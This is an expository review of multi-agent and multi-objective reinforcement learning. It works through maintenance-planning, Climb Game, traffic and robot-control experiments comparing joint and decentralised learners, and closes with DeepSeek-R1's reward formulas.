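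Bhustali and colleagues varied the redundancy of a four-component system. The series version works only if all four components work, the parallel version needs just one, and two other versions need three and two, respectively.

SARSOP, a planning program that is given all the probabilities in the task, produces the reference plan. It computes which joint action to take for the beliefs that are likely to arise, where a belief is the set of probabilities that each component is in each condition, given past inspections and repairs. It also computes a lower limit on the cost of any plan.

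Bhustali and colleagues compared this plan with nine learning algorithms.

| Algorithms | Information used when acting | How they choose |
|---|---|---|
| DDQN, JAC | Beliefs about all four components | One choice among 81 joint actions |
| DCMAC | Beliefs about all four components | A separate choice for each component |
| IACC, MAPPO, VDN, QMIX | Belief about one component; shared information during training | A separate choice for each component |
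| IAC, IPPO | Belief about one component, also during training | A separate choice for each component |

They trained each algorithm ten times on each system and tested the policies in 100,000 simulated runs.

### Losses in series and parallel systems

The next table shows how much more the learned policies cost than the reference plan. It uses the best of each algorithm's ten runs and averages over the algorithms in each column.

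| Components needed | Cost of reference plan | Extra cost, two joint-action learners | Extra cost, seven other learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 (series) | 747.5 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 3 of 4 | 303.9 | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| 2 of 4 | 138.6 | 3.0% | 5.6% |
| 1 of 4 (parallel) | 50.4 | 0.9% | 10.3% |

The seven algorithms that chose actions separately lost almost nothing in the series system and about a tenth in the parallel one, where the best of them, IACC, lost 6.3%. The percentage is higher in the parallel system partly because that system is cheap to run. In absolute terms, their average loss was 2.0 in the series system, 6.6 when three components had to work, 7.8 when two had to work, and 5.2 in the parallel system. But the joint-action learners also lost money in the middle two systems. Compared with joint choices, separate ones were 0.5 cheaper in the series system and 1.7 cheaper when three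 components had to work, but 3.7 more expensive when two had to work and 4.7 more expensive in the parallel system.

Choosing the best of ten runs makes the less reliable algorithms look better than they are. In the parallel system, the seven algorithms' median runs lost about 16% on average. Joint-action learning was not always reliable either. DDQN stayed within 2% of the reference in all ten runs, but four of JAC's ten runs lost almost 7%. The reference plan maintains the first two components and lets the other two fail, whereas JAC maintained only the second component in its worst run.

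Redundancy makes it harder for agents to decide separately because one repair can substitute for another. In a series system, every component has to work, so each agent can judge its own component largely by itself. In a parallel system, whether a repair is worth paying for depends on what the other agents do.

Bhustali and colleagues illustrate this with a single decision about two failed components, where the repairs cost 50 and 30 and a system failure costs 240. The rewards in a parallel system are as follows.

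| | Second agent does nothing | Second agent repairs |
|---|---|---|
| First agent does nothing | −240 | −30 |
| First agent repairs | −50 | −80 |

The best plan is to repair only the second component. VDN estimates the value of a joint action by adding one number per agent. If the training data contain all four joint actions equally often, each agent's number for an action reflects the average result over the other agent's two actions. For the first agent, repairing averages −65 and doing nothing averages −135. For the second, the averages are −55 and −145. Both agents therefore repair, for a total cost of 80 instead of 30.

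In the series version, repairing both components is correct, and the averages favour repairing by the same amounts, 70 and 90. VDN's estimates therefore favour the same actions in both systems. This is only a tendency, because the mix of data changes as the agents learn. Once the second agent repairs at least 80% of the time, doing nothing becomes the better choice for the first. In the full experiment, VDN matched the reference in the series system and lost 15.4% in the parallel one, the largest loss among the nine algorithms.

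### What the small size leaves open

SARSOP could handle at most four components. Even then, it ran for 48 hours on each system and stopped before its upper and lower bounds met. In the parallel system, the approximate lower bound is 43.7, so the reference plan may cost up to 15% more than the true optimum. If so, every learner's loss would be larger, but their order would not change.

The small size also suits the joint-action learners, because a network can easily have 81 outputs. Ten components would need 59,049 outputs, and a hundred would need about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Separate agents are meant for systems of that size, where nobody can compute the reference. The experiment therefore shows that separate choices can lose about 10% where a joint alternative exists, but not how much they lose where there is none, or whether the loss grows or shrinks with the number of components.

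Earlier studies of up to 100 components compared learning algorithms with hand-written rules instead, such as inspecting at fixed intervals and repairing components that look badly damaged. Bhustali and colleagues' results show that such comparisons can be misleading. In the parallel system, VDN's best policy cost 17% less than the best rule they found but 15% more than the reference plan.

The trend looks solid because it also appeared with two and three components, with a smaller penalty for failure, and with another group's implementations of three of the algorithms. But Bhustali and colleagues tuned all the algorithms on the system that needs three of four components, so better settings for the parallel system might have reduced the losses there.

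### The Climb Game

DCMAC's results are the most informative because DCMAC has all the information the joint-action learners have and still lost 6.8% in the parallel system. Bhustali and colleagues looked for the reason in the Climb Game, which Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier introduced in 1998. Two agents each choose A, B or C, and both receive the reward in the table.

| | Agent 1 chooses A | Agent 1 chooses B | Agent 1 chooses C |
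|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 chooses A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 2 chooses B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 2 chooses C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The agents play 25 rounds, so the highest possible total is 11 × 25 = 275. Agents that adjust their choices separately tend to get stuck below it:

1. At first both choose at random. A then earns each agent −6.3 on average, because the partner often picks B. C has the best average for both agents, so they drift towards it and earn 5.
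2. With agent 1 at C, agent 2 does better by switching to B, which earns 6.
3. With agent 2 at B, agent 1 also does better at B, which earns 7.
4. Now neither agent can gain by changing alone. If one tries A, the team gets −30.

To get from 7 to 11, both agents must switch at the same time. If agent 2 chooses only between A and B, agent 1 gains from choosing A only when agent 2 chooses A at least 47% of the time.

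Both joint-action learners reliably earned 275 because they treat "both choose A" as a single action with a value of 11. DCMAC earned 175, or 7 per round, in every run. IACC usually ended at 175 too, and VDN never earned more than 150, or 6 per round.

DCMAC lacked a learning step that updates both agents' policies jointly. It had all the information it needed, because the game has nothing to observe, and it could express the best policy, since "always A" for each agent is enough. An engineer who gives every agent all the observations has therefore shared information between the agents but hasn't made them choose jointly.

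The maintenance results support the same conclusion. In the parallel system, DCMAC, which uses beliefs about all four components, lost 6.8% in its best run, while IACC, which uses a belief about only one, lost 6.3%. Missing information seems to have mattered more for consistency across runs, as DCMAC's median run lost 7% and IACC's lost 10%. Nobody has computed the best possible plan for agents that see only their own components, so the exact loss from missing information is unknown.

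The advantage of joint choice extends beyond two agents. De Kock, Pretorius and Shock (2025), in *Is an Exponentially Growing Action Space Really That Bad?*, built a similar game for any number of agents. In this game, fully central learning found the best outcome and decentralised learning failed. They report the same trends on more modern test tasks.

### The lazy agent

In an influential early experiment, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017, *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*) trained pairs of agents in small mazes, where each agent could see only two squares to either side and four squares ahead. A central controller that received both agents' observations repeatedly learned to use one agent and leave the other idle, which the researchers called the "lazy agent" problem.

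They explain it with a football team whose reward is the number of goals. Suppose one player scores on half of their shots and the other on a tenth. Each shot the weaker player takes instead of the stronger one lowers the team's expected score by 0.4 goals, so the controller learns not to let the weaker player shoot. That player then never gets the practice that might have made both players good.

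This is a failure of exploration, because a better controller exists but the algorithm doesn't find it. JAC's worst run on the parallel system looks similar, since three of the four agents never did anything, but that idleness was mostly right, and only the first agent should have been working. DDQN avoided the problem in all ten runs, so central learning can leave an agent idle but doesn't always do so.

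Separate learners also had difficulty in the mazes, because an agent that learns from the team reward gets credit for things its partner did out of sight and may then repeat whatever it was doing at the time. Sunehag and colleagues' method, VDN, did much better than central or independent learning. Their results for VDN against joint-action learning therefore differ from those of the maintenance study. One likely reason is that some maze tasks had rewards that split naturally between the agents, as in the series system.

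### Two hands at one piano

More recently, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *MUSIC*, trained two simulated hands, each with 44 muscle units, to play the piano. Low-level networks control the muscles, and a higher level decides how the hands should move to play a given piece. They tried two designs for the higher level, one with a single policy for both hands and one with a separate policy for each hand. In both designs, every policy receives the musical score and the positions of both hands.

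The single policy needed about 30% more training to reach the same performance. Since training takes roughly a week per piece, that is about two extra days. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller set of actions that each separate policy has to explore. The rewards may also have made it easier for each separate policy to learn which movements worked, because it earns credit only for its own hand's notes, although a wrong note from either hand counts against both. This comparison measures learning speed and doesn't show that a single policy would remain worse with enough training.

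The separate rewards require someone to assign each note to a hand. Xu and colleagues follow the notation, giving bass-clef notes to the left hand and treble-clef notes to the right, but they don't need to specify fingers. Without this assignment, the algorithm gives each note to the nearest finger, so a hand can improve its own reward by staying away from the keys, where it has no notes to miss. They found that a single policy did better without the assignment.

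So both designs can leave an agent idle. A single controller may do this because the agent's practice temporarily hurts the team, whereas an agent with its own reward may stay idle because doing so increases that reward.

### Checking whether a comparison is fair

Because results go in both directions, it is important to know whether an experiment measures the effect of using one controller instead of several agents or the effect of some other difference between the two programs. Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, using tabular learners in a game where two predators chase two prey on a grid. In independent Q-learning, each agent keeps a table for its own five actions. In central Q-learning, each team keeps one table for its 25 joint actions and learns from the sum of its members' rewards.

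Central learning did worse for both predators and prey, clearly so in 22 of 24 comparisons on the smaller grid and in all 24 on the larger one. Predators that learned centrally took up to 18 steps longer to catch prey, and prey that learned centrally were caught up to 24 steps sooner. But a predator could catch prey alone in this game, so there was little reward for coordination.

The agents in the central learners also chose their actions separately. Each agent averaged the joint table over everything its partner might do and picked its own best action. In the Climb Game, this averaging makes both agents choose C even when the table is perfectly accurate, for a reward of 5 instead of 11.

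Atif and colleagues therefore tested another version in which the predators took the best joint action in the table. In one setting, with fast prey and unlimited stamina on the smaller grid, this cut the time needed for two captures from 40.8 steps to 23.7. On the larger grid, it made the predators slower in every setting. The difference between the grids probably comes from how much of the table the predators had filled in.

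| | 5×5 grid | 8×8 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Possible states that the agents visited | 92–99% | 40–58% |
| Visits in which the team had never tried the joint action it rated best | 14–27% | 80–94% |
| Greatest benefit of choosing jointly | 42% faster capture | None |

All values started at zero and most rewards were negative, so untried actions looked better than tried ones. On the larger grid, the joint action with the highest value was usually one that had not been tried. Atif and colleagues see the same pattern in de Kock and colleagues' results, where a central controller did better with ample experience but lost its advantage in larger settings.

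The rule for choosing between equally valued actions mattered as much as the learning method. The usual code for independent learners picks the first of the tied actions in the list, while the code for central learners picks one at random. On the larger grid, with these defaults, games between independent teams ended sooner than games between central teams in five of six settings. When both methods broke ties at random, games between central teams ended sooner in five of six. The first action in the list was a move to the right, so agents that broke ties by list order tended to move the same way without having learned to coordinate.

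Atif and colleagues recommend three checks:

- Test trained agents and random agents against the same random opponents, to confirm that the trained ones have learned something.
- Measure how many states and joint actions the agents have tried, and how often the action they rate best is one they have never tried.
- Use the same rule for breaking ties in all the methods, and report it.

The first check alone is not enough, because the agents on the larger grid passed it and the tie rule still decided the winner.

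When two teams compete, researchers should also vary the opponents. If central predators are slow to catch prey and central prey are easy to catch, the two weaknesses partly cancel when central teams play each other. On the smaller grid, games between central teams lasted 7.6 steps longer than games between independent teams at equal speeds, but 8.3 steps less when the predators were faster and stamina was limited. A researcher who tested only these pairings would conclude that the better method depends on speed. Testing each method against both kinds of opponent showed that central learning was worse in both roles under almost all conditions.

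The maintenance study meets these standards fairly well. Bhustali and colleagues tested all the algorithms in the same environment and compared them with the same reference plan, and 81 joint actions are few enough for the learners to try each one often. But they didn't report how often the learners tried each one, and the larger systems that matter in practice would probably fail a coverage check.

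### Training together and acting separately

Centralised training with decentralised execution, the method used for the nine traffic lights in Athens, is a compromise between one controller and fully independent agents. It suits tasks where engineers can collect all the information in a simulator but the agents can't share it after training.

VDN is one of the simplest versions. Each agent has a network that estimates the value of its own actions from its own observations. During training, the algorithm adds the values of the chosen actions, compares the sum with the team's results, and adjusts all the networks to reduce the error. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) explains that this scales well because the largest possible sum is the sum of each agent's largest value, so the algorithm doesn't have to search the joint actions. After training, each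 agent picks its own best action. The drawback is the additive form, which produced the wrong recommendation for the two failed components.

MAPPO instead evaluates the agents' actions during training with a central critic, a value estimate that uses all agents' observations. IACC does the same, while in their counterparts, IPPO and IAC, each critic uses only one agent's observations. Bhustali and colleagues' results for the parallel system allow a direct comparison.

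| Policy training | Critic | Extra cost, best run | Extra cost, median run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic with stored experience | Central (IACC) | 6.3% | 10% |
| Actor-critic with stored experience | Local (IAC) | 14.9% | 31% |
| PPO | Central (MAPPO) | 7.4% | 13% |
| PPO | Local (IPPO) | 8.6% | 11% |

The central critic greatly improved the method that learns from stored experience. With a local critic, two of that method's ten runs cost more than four times as much as the reference plan. The central critic made little difference with PPO, and results varied less from run to run with local critics (IPPO). A central critic can thus make an unreliable algorithm train more steadily, but it doesn't guarantee a better policy.

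A central critic also leaves the Climb Game's trap in place. When agent 1 tries A while agent 2 plays B, the critic correctly gives the result a low value. Each agent then adjusts its own policy, and neither adjustment leads to the joint switch that would earn a higher reward. Bhustali and colleagues add that a local critic averages over the other agents' behaviour anyway, because that behaviour affects the results it learns from.

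Akella (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, compares MAPPO, which uses a central critic, with IPPO, which does not, in a task where three agents should cover three landmarks. MAPPO earned an average reward of 1.9 and IPPO earned −23.2, yet MAPPO covered only 0.27 landmarks on average and IPPO covered 0.96. Because the method with the higher reward did worse at the stated goal, and the experiment used only one task and three training runs per method, it is weak evidence on whether a central critic improves coordination.

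Imitation can solve the problem of joint choice. In *CESMA*, Lin, Debord and colleagues (2019) first train a central expert that sees all observations. The separate agents then act in the environment while the expert labels each situation with the joint action it would have taken, and each agent learns to copy its own part of that action. If the expert has learned that both agents should choose A in the Climb Game, each agent only has to copy "A", so the agents don't need to discover the switch themselves. The expert still has to solve the joint problem first, so this approach works only where central training works.

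No training method can give agents information they lack when they act. If two situations look identical to an agent but the expert would give it different instructions in each, the agent must act wrongly in at least one. The two rescuers with conflicting signals face this problem. Lin and colleagues proved that the resulting loss doesn't disappear with more training, although it was sometimes negligible in their experiments. Communication between the agents can remove this loss if the messages distinguish all the situations in which the expert's instructions differ.

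Central training also gets harder as teams grow. In *Revisiting Cooperative Off-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Xie and Lu found that errors in the estimated values of joint actions get worse with more agents, mainly because the algorithm has to estimate values for joint actions missing from its data. This is the same coverage problem as in the larger grid, and it also affects methods whose agents act separately if their training relies on joint values.

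An auto-regressive controller chooses each agent's action in turn, so it can control all the agents without listing every joint action. Aso-Mollar and Onaindia (2025), in *An Efficient Approach for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning Problems*, trained such controllers for nine tasks. The best runs solved all nine, but the average results were much weaker, especially at a road junction where cars had to avoid each other. With four cars, the best run scored −0.34 and the average was −1,860, although the penalty for each collision was only 10. They suspect that the method works better when agents can act independently. They didn't compare it with a controller that chooses among joint actions, so the task or the training could also be the cause.

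*Action-Graph Policies* (2026) proposes a network that represents each agent's actions as nodes in a graph and learns how these actions depend on each other. The network can express rules such as "exactly two agents act". The parallel maintenance system needs a similar rule, under which agents 1 and 2 maintain their components while agents 3 and 4 save their money.

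## Experiments on tasks with several agents and several objectives

Few experiments use tasks with both several agents and several objectives. The baselines that Felten and colleagues published with MOMAland in 2024 apply each reduction to such a task.

### MOMAland's baselines

Felten and colleagues tested their outer loop on a task in which two-legged walkers carry a package too large for any one of them. The two objectives are to move forward and to keep the package steady. They trained the walkers for 500,000 steps with each of 20 evenly spaced weight vectors, or 10 million steps in all, and repeated this with ten random seeds. All the measures of the policy set improved during training. In the run with the largest hypervolume, 4 of the 20 policies were undominated.

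The reward function may partly explain the low number. Dropping the package subtracts 100 from both objectives, so a policy that drops it will usually be worse on both than one that doesn't, regardless of the weights used in training. Some of the other 16 weight vectors may therefore have produced walkers that drop the package instead of new trade-offs, and others may have produced near-copies of the four good policies. Telling these cases apart would require the true front, which is unknown for most MOMAland tasks.

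The researchers tested centralisation on an 8-by-8 grid where two agents collect items of three colours, with one objective per colour. A single controller moved both agents and received the sum of their rewards. The researchers trained it with two algorithms, GPI-LS and PCN (Pareto conditioned networks), for 150,000 steps each, with five seeds. GPI-LS searches for policies that are best under some weights. PCN learns to produce a requested vector of returns, so it can also reach outcomes in concave parts of the Pareto front. The two had similar hypervolume and expected utility, and PCN found about one more solution on average, so considering only weighted sums lost little in this task.

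These tests show that both reductions run and learn, but they don't measure what either one loses. They used different tasks for the outer loop and the controller, and compared neither with a method that keeps agents and objectives separate. The grid is also an easy case for a controller, because the two agents have few joint actions, they see the whole grid, and nothing random happens after the start.

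### Four thousand drivers and a shortcut

In MOMAland's road network, a task with individual rewards, a weighted sum improves coordination. Each of 4,200 drivers travels from S to T and has two objectives, a short travel time and a low toll. The three routes run through V, through W, or along a shortcut from S to V to W to T.

The following simplified travel times give the same averages that Felten and colleagues report. The roads SV and WT each take 3 minutes, plus 6 minutes times the share of drivers who use it. The roads VT and SW always take 9 minutes, and the link from V to W takes no time.

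If half the drivers go through V and half through W, everyone needs 6 + 9 = 15 minutes. But a single driver who takes the shortcut replaces a 9-minute road with a 6-minute one and arrives in 12 minutes. As more drivers take the shortcut, SV and WT slow down, but it remains the fastest route until everyone uses it. SV and WT then take 9 minutes each, so everyone needs 18 minutes. This is an example of Braess's paradox, in which adding a road can make every trip slower.

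The toll on each road equals the total delay that one more driver causes the others on it. On SV and WT, this is 6 times the share of drivers using the road. On the 9-minute roads it is zero, because traffic doesn't slow them down. Suppose all drivers put weight w on the toll and 1 − w on time, and let F be the share of drivers on SV, which equals the share on WT. A driver gains by switching to the shortcut only if

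(1 − w)(3 + 6F) + 6wF < 9(1 − w),

which simplifies to F < 1 − w. When nobody uses the shortcut, F is 0.5, so a toll weight of 0.5 is just enough to keep drivers off it.

| Weight on toll | Drivers on the shortcut | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 18.0 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 16.9 |
| 0.3 | 40% | 15.5 |
| 0.5 or more | 0% | 15.0 |

Felten and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave every driver a separate Q-learner. With all the weight on time, the average settled at 18. Even a toll weight of 0.1 reduced it, and weights of 0.5 or more brought it down to 15.

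The weighted sum helps here because the toll measures the delay each driver causes others. At equal weights, a driver counts a minute of that delay as much as a minute of their own, so a choice that improves the driver's own score also reduces total travel time. Tolls on randomly chosen roads, which MOMAland also offers, would not have this effect.

A controller could order the even split directly. It would have 3⁴²⁰⁰ joint actions, but it only needs to decide how many drivers take each route, which leaves about 8.8 million options. It would also need authority over every driver. Tolls don't require that authority, but whoever sets them must know how traffic slows each road. Tolls also don't automatically make drivers better off. In the simplified network, each driver pays a toll of 3 under the even split, so time plus toll is 18 again. The drivers gain only if they benefit from the revenue.

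### A crowded beach

In the beach task, each tourist ends up on one of five sections of beach. One objective rewards a comfortable number of visitors, and the other an even mix of two types of tourist. Felten and colleagues tested 50 tourists with a capacity of 3 per section, and 100 tourists with a capacity of 5. All tourists were independent Q-learners with equal weights on the two objectives. Depending on the version, each tourist received either the reward of their own section or the sum of the rewards over all sections.

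The summed reward gave better results at both sizes. The comfort objective shows why it can help. A section with x visitors and a capacity of 3 earns x·e^(−x/3), which is highest at x = 3. For 50 tourists, the best plan puts 3 in each of four sections and the other 38 in the fifth. This earns 4.41, while putting ten in every section earns 1.78. Under individual rewards, a tourist in the crowded section earns almost nothing and could earn 1.05 by moving to a quiet one, so the quiet sections soon fill up. Under the summed reward, the same move lowers everyone's reward from 4.41 to 4.37, so nobody has a reason to make it.

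Even with the summed reward, the learners could not maintain a good arrangement. Their average reward was higher during early exploration than later. Felten and colleagues conclude that the task needs additional coordination mechanisms. The numbers above fit this conclusion. Each tourist received the reward a single controller would receive but could choose only its own move, which changes the total by about 1% while 49 others are also moving. The learning rate may also have contributed, because it stayed at 0.5, so each new result replaced half of the previous estimate.

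### Methods designed for both

MO-MIX (2023) was an early deep-learning method that could use one network to learn a set of trade-offs for a team. Three newer methods are MOMA-AC (Callaghan, Mason and Mannion, 2025), PCMA (Wang and colleagues) and MIRL (Xia and Herrmann).

| | MOMA-AC | PCMA | MIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2025 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| Tasks | Three simulated robots | Particles, drones, walkers, StarCraft battles | Four particle tasks |
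| Agents | 1 to 6 | 2 to 8 | 2 or 3 |
| Objectives | 2 | 2 or 3 | 2 |
| Seeds | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison with one controller | Yes | No | No |

All three use weighted sums, but they differ from the simple reductions in when they apply the weights, whose weights they use, and whether they train a separate network for each weight vector.

### MOMA-AC

Callaghan and colleagues divided the joints of simulated robots among several agents. Each agent sees its own joints and the neighbouring ones. The agents must balance speed against effort in HalfCheetah and Walker, and speed against height in Hopper.

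MOMA-AC combines one network for all objective weights with centralised training and decentralised execution. The agents share the network's lower layers, but each has its own output layer. A central critic estimates the return on each objective separately.

One version, MOMA-TD3, trains two critics and uses the one with the lower weighted estimate, which counteracts learned critics' tendency to overestimate. The other, MOMA-DDPG, has one critic. Callaghan and colleagues compared both versions with an outer loop that also used two critics, and with independent learners that each trained their own network for all weights. The table gives the expected utility, averaged over ten seeds.

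| Robot | Agents | MOMA-TD3 | MOMA-DDPG | Outer loop | Independent learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 1,589 | 1,157 | 962 | – |
| HalfCheetah | 2 | 1,967 | 724 | 887 | 1,095 |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 1,638 | 108 | 1,162 | 576 |
| Hopper | 1 | 455 | 449 | 118 | – |
| Hopper | 3 | 447 | 767 | 158 | 102 |
| Walker | 1 | 302 | 198 | 113 | – |
| Walker | 2 | 446 | 417 | 149 | 196 |

MOMA-TD3 was significantly better than the outer loop in six of the seven settings, and better than independent learners in all four settings with several agents. With six agents, the independent learners found roughly 20 undominated policies, about as many as MOMA-TD3, but their expected utility was only a third as high.

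The outer loop may have had too few weight vectors or too little training to perform well. Callaghan and colleagues report 500,000 training steps per setting, but not how many weight vectors they used in the outer loop or whether they split the steps among those vectors. The loop kept only 1.8 to 2.8 policies on average, and the variation between runs is consistent with a maximum of three policies. MOMAland's outer loop, by comparison, trained for 500,000 steps on each of 20 weight vectors. The results support using one network when training time is short, but they don't show how well an outer loop would perform with a finer grid of weights and more training.

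This experiment also covers all four combinations of the two choices. On HalfCheetah, replacing two agents with one controller for all joints lowered expected utility from 1,967 to 1,589 with a single network for all weights, but raised it from 887 to 962 with the outer loop. The choice between a single network and an outer loop mattered much more than the number of agents.

For MOMA-TD3, no difference between one agent and several was statistically significant. Results varied so much between seeds that even the increase from 1,589 to 1,967 could be due to chance, so the tests may have missed real differences. MOMA-DDPG did significantly worse with six agents than with one on HalfCheetah, but significantly better with several agents on Hopper and Walker.

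MOMA-DDPG's single critic overestimated utility on HalfCheetah by about 12,000 on average, although the error varied widely, which helps explain the method's poor results there. MOMA-TD3 underestimated utility by 38. A method can thus fail at a multi-agent task because of a weakness in the single-agent algorithm it is based on.

### Coordinated preferences

Wang and colleagues use several objectives to help a team reach one goal. In their simplest task, two agents must cover two landmarks, and the team is rewarded when each landmark has an agent. This reward is rare early in training, so each agent also receives two guiding rewards, one for approaching each landmark. PCMA learns different weights for different agents, and in this task each agent came to favour a different landmark.

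A small calculation illustrates the benefit. Two agents choose positions on a line, and the team does best with one at 0.5 and the other at −0.5. Two guiding rewards act on each agent, one pulling it towards 1 and the other towards −1.

| Weights on the two guiding rewards | Final positions | Team return |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents (0.5, 0.5), the best shared weights | 0.25 and −0.25 | −1.5625 |
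| First agent (0.75, 0.25), second (0.25, 0.75) | 0.5 and −0.5 | −1.5 |
| The same weights, swapped | 0 and 0 | −1.75 |

Different weights help only if each agent gets the right ones. In this example, though, agents that followed only the team reward would also reach the best positions, so the example shows that badly chosen guidance can hurt, not that the task needs separate weights. Guidance is more useful in the landmark task, where agents rarely receive the team reward.

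The main experiment compared PCMA with three methods that gave every guiding reward the same weight. MAPPO was the strongest overall. The table gives success rates averaged over three seeds.

| Task | Agents | MAPPO | Best of the three baselines | PCMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover landmarks | 2 | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Catch prey safely | 4 | 91% | 91% | 96% |
| Drones catch a target | 4 | 53% | 87% | 94% |
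| StarCraft, three marines | 3 | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| StarCraft, mixed units | 5 | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| StarCraft, eight marines | 8 | 80% | 80% | 87% |

PCMA did at least as well as the best baseline in every task, but most margins were small. In the walker task, its team travelled 94 units against 75 for the best baseline, but the standard deviation was 31. All the PPO-based methods used the same basic settings, but PCMA had two extra coefficients, whose values Wang and colleagues varied between tasks.

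Equal weights are an especially weak baseline when the objectives are the distances to two landmarks. The sum of these distances is the same at every point on the straight line between the landmarks, so the guidance gives an agent no reason to go to either one. MOMAland's wrapper already allows separate weights for each agent, so an engineer could give the first agent (1, 0) and the second (0, 1). Comparing PCMA against these hand-chosen weights would show how much learning the weights helps. Wang and colleagues did test random weights and identical learned weights in the landmark task, and they conclude that random diversity alone doesn't explain the gain.

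They also tested the idea at a simulated junction without signals, the situation they use to argue for different weights. Up to ten cars at a time chose their speeds, with no safety system to prevent collisions. The first version set initial weights by the direction a car came from, then adjusted them during training. It completed 69.6% of trips, compared with 68.6% for SAC, an ordinary single-objective algorithm, a difference within the variation between seeds. A second version pushed the weights of the two groups of cars apart. Its collision rate was 23%, compared with 32% for SAC, but it completed 29% fewer trips per hour. Separate weights therefore produced more cautious driving here but did not clearly improve overall performance.

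### Credit for each objective

In MIRL, Xia and Herrmann give each agent separate credit for each objective. Suppose a delivery robot's action delivers two more parcels and uses one more unit of energy than its usual behaviour would. Its credit is (2, −1). If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the algorithm uses the weighted sum, 1.1, to adjust the robot's policy.

The experiment has four particle tasks. In three of them, three agents cover landmarks, form a circle or form a line. In the fourth, two agents exchange messages to learn where to go. The second objective is always to save energy. All methods had a fair budget of 5 million training steps per task. Every method except MO-MIX, including MIRL, used an outer loop that divided these steps among 21 weight vectors, leaving about 238,000 for each.

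The next table gives hypervolumes averaged over three seeds. The MAPPO column shows results for the better of two central critics, and the MIRL column shows results for the version in which agents change their weights as the situation changes. Like MIRL, MO-COMA calculates credit for each objective, but it gives every agent the team's weights.

| Task | Independent PPO | MAPPO | MO-MIX | MO-COMA | MIRL |
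|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 1,223 | 1,512 | 1,213 | 1,570 | 1,595 |
| Circle | 1,360 | 1,975 | 1,526 | 2,179 | 2,196 |
| Line | 1,245 | 1,697 | 1,239 | 1,959 | 1,966 |
| Messages | 1,844 | 2,413 | 2,016 | 2,567 | 2,587 |

MIRL's hypervolume was 5% to 16% higher than MAPPO's, and its expected utility was 2% to 6% higher. MO-COMA accounts for most of this gain. Letting agents learn their own weights added between 0.4% and 1.6%, which in three of the four tasks was less than the variation between seeds. Xia and Herrmann suggest that learning the weights helps most with the landmarks, where agents must keep adjusting to each other.

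The reason MO-COMA beats MAPPO is less clear. If all agents use the team's weights and the critic is exact, it makes no difference whether the rewards are weighted before or after credit is computed. The robot's credit of (2, −1) becomes 1.1 after weighting, and a critic that weighted the rewards first would also give 1.1. The benefit must therefore come from more accurate learning or from other differences between the programs. Only MO-COMA's agents had networks with memory, which could help particularly with messages, and the two programs used different learning rates. A version of MO-COMA that weighted the rewards first would have isolated the effect of separate credit for each objective, but the experiment did not include one.

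Central information during training clearly helped, as MAPPO's hypervolume was 24% to 45% higher than independent PPO's. In the maintenance study by Bhustali and colleagues, however, a central critic made little difference to PPO.

MO-MIX's low scores are weak evidence about the method itself, partly because it had to choose among five discrete moves while the other methods could apply any force in any direction. Energy use grows with the square of the force, so applying half the force for twice as long uses half the energy. If MO-MIX's moves always used full force, it could not save energy this way. Xia and Herrmann also kept the settings from the original MO-MIX paper and acknowledge that the method may be sensitive to them.

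Testing a single controller as well would have been informative. The number of joint actions would not have been an obstacle, because the controller would have to output only six numbers, a direction and a force for each of the three agents.

### Settings that remain almost untested

In the tests of MOMA-AC, PCMA and MIRL, all agents work towards a shared result. The drivers and the beach tourists can have individual rewards, but their weights are known and identical. Felten and colleagues found little work on agents with individual rewards and unknown utility functions. They knew of few methods that could find a set of Pareto-Nash equilibria, and their main example works only for games with a special structure, such as symmetry between the players.

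Separate weights for each agent would make an outer loop impractical, as with the nine traffic lights in Athens. It is also unclear how to score the result, because hypervolume and expected utility assume that all agents share one vector of returns.

Several other settings are nearly as empty:

- **Learning preferences while acting.** In 2024, Felten and colleagues knew of no work in which several agents learn what their users want while also learning how to act.
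- **Non-linear utility over many steps.** Most studies of individual utility functions use games with a single step. There is very little work on groups in which some agents care about the utility of the average and others about average utility.
- **Random events.** In MOMAland's own overview, only one of 13 tasks has random transitions. If the starting state and the policies are also fixed, every run gives the same result, so the two ways of averaging can't differ.
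- **Many objectives.** The tests of MOMA-AC, PCMA and MIRL have at most three objectives, although MOMAland's version of Connect Four allows up to 20.

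## Weighted rewards and single controllers in large systems

The developer of a language model usually wants its answers to be correct, safe, readable and short. Each of these can be an objective with its own reward, and reinforcement learning then trains one policy on all the rewards. There is only one agent, so of the two reductions only scalarisation matters. Each answer is a complete run, which the model writes token by token, and the rewards usually arrive at the end.

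### The sum in DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on a model that learned to reason, gives its reward formulas in full. A first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained on mathematics, programming and logic with two equally weighted rewards:

reward = accuracy + format

The accuracy reward checks the final answer against a known solution or runs the code on test cases. The format reward checks that the model has put its reasoning between the required markers. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

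R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese. For the main model, DeepSeek added a third reward, the proportion of words in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent and hardly changed mathematics scores, but it slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek used the reward anyway because people prefer readable text.

The final stage used a longer formula:

reward = reasoning + general + language

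Each answer receives only some of the terms in this sum over objectives. Answers to mathematics problems receive the rule-based rewards, while answers to everyday requests receive a score from a reward model, a network that predicts human judgements. DeepSeek assigned each everyday request to either a helpfulness dataset or a safety dataset, and the answer receives only the matching score. The formula therefore never weighs helpfulness against safety within one answer. The mix of training questions sets the balance between them, as in multi-task learning.

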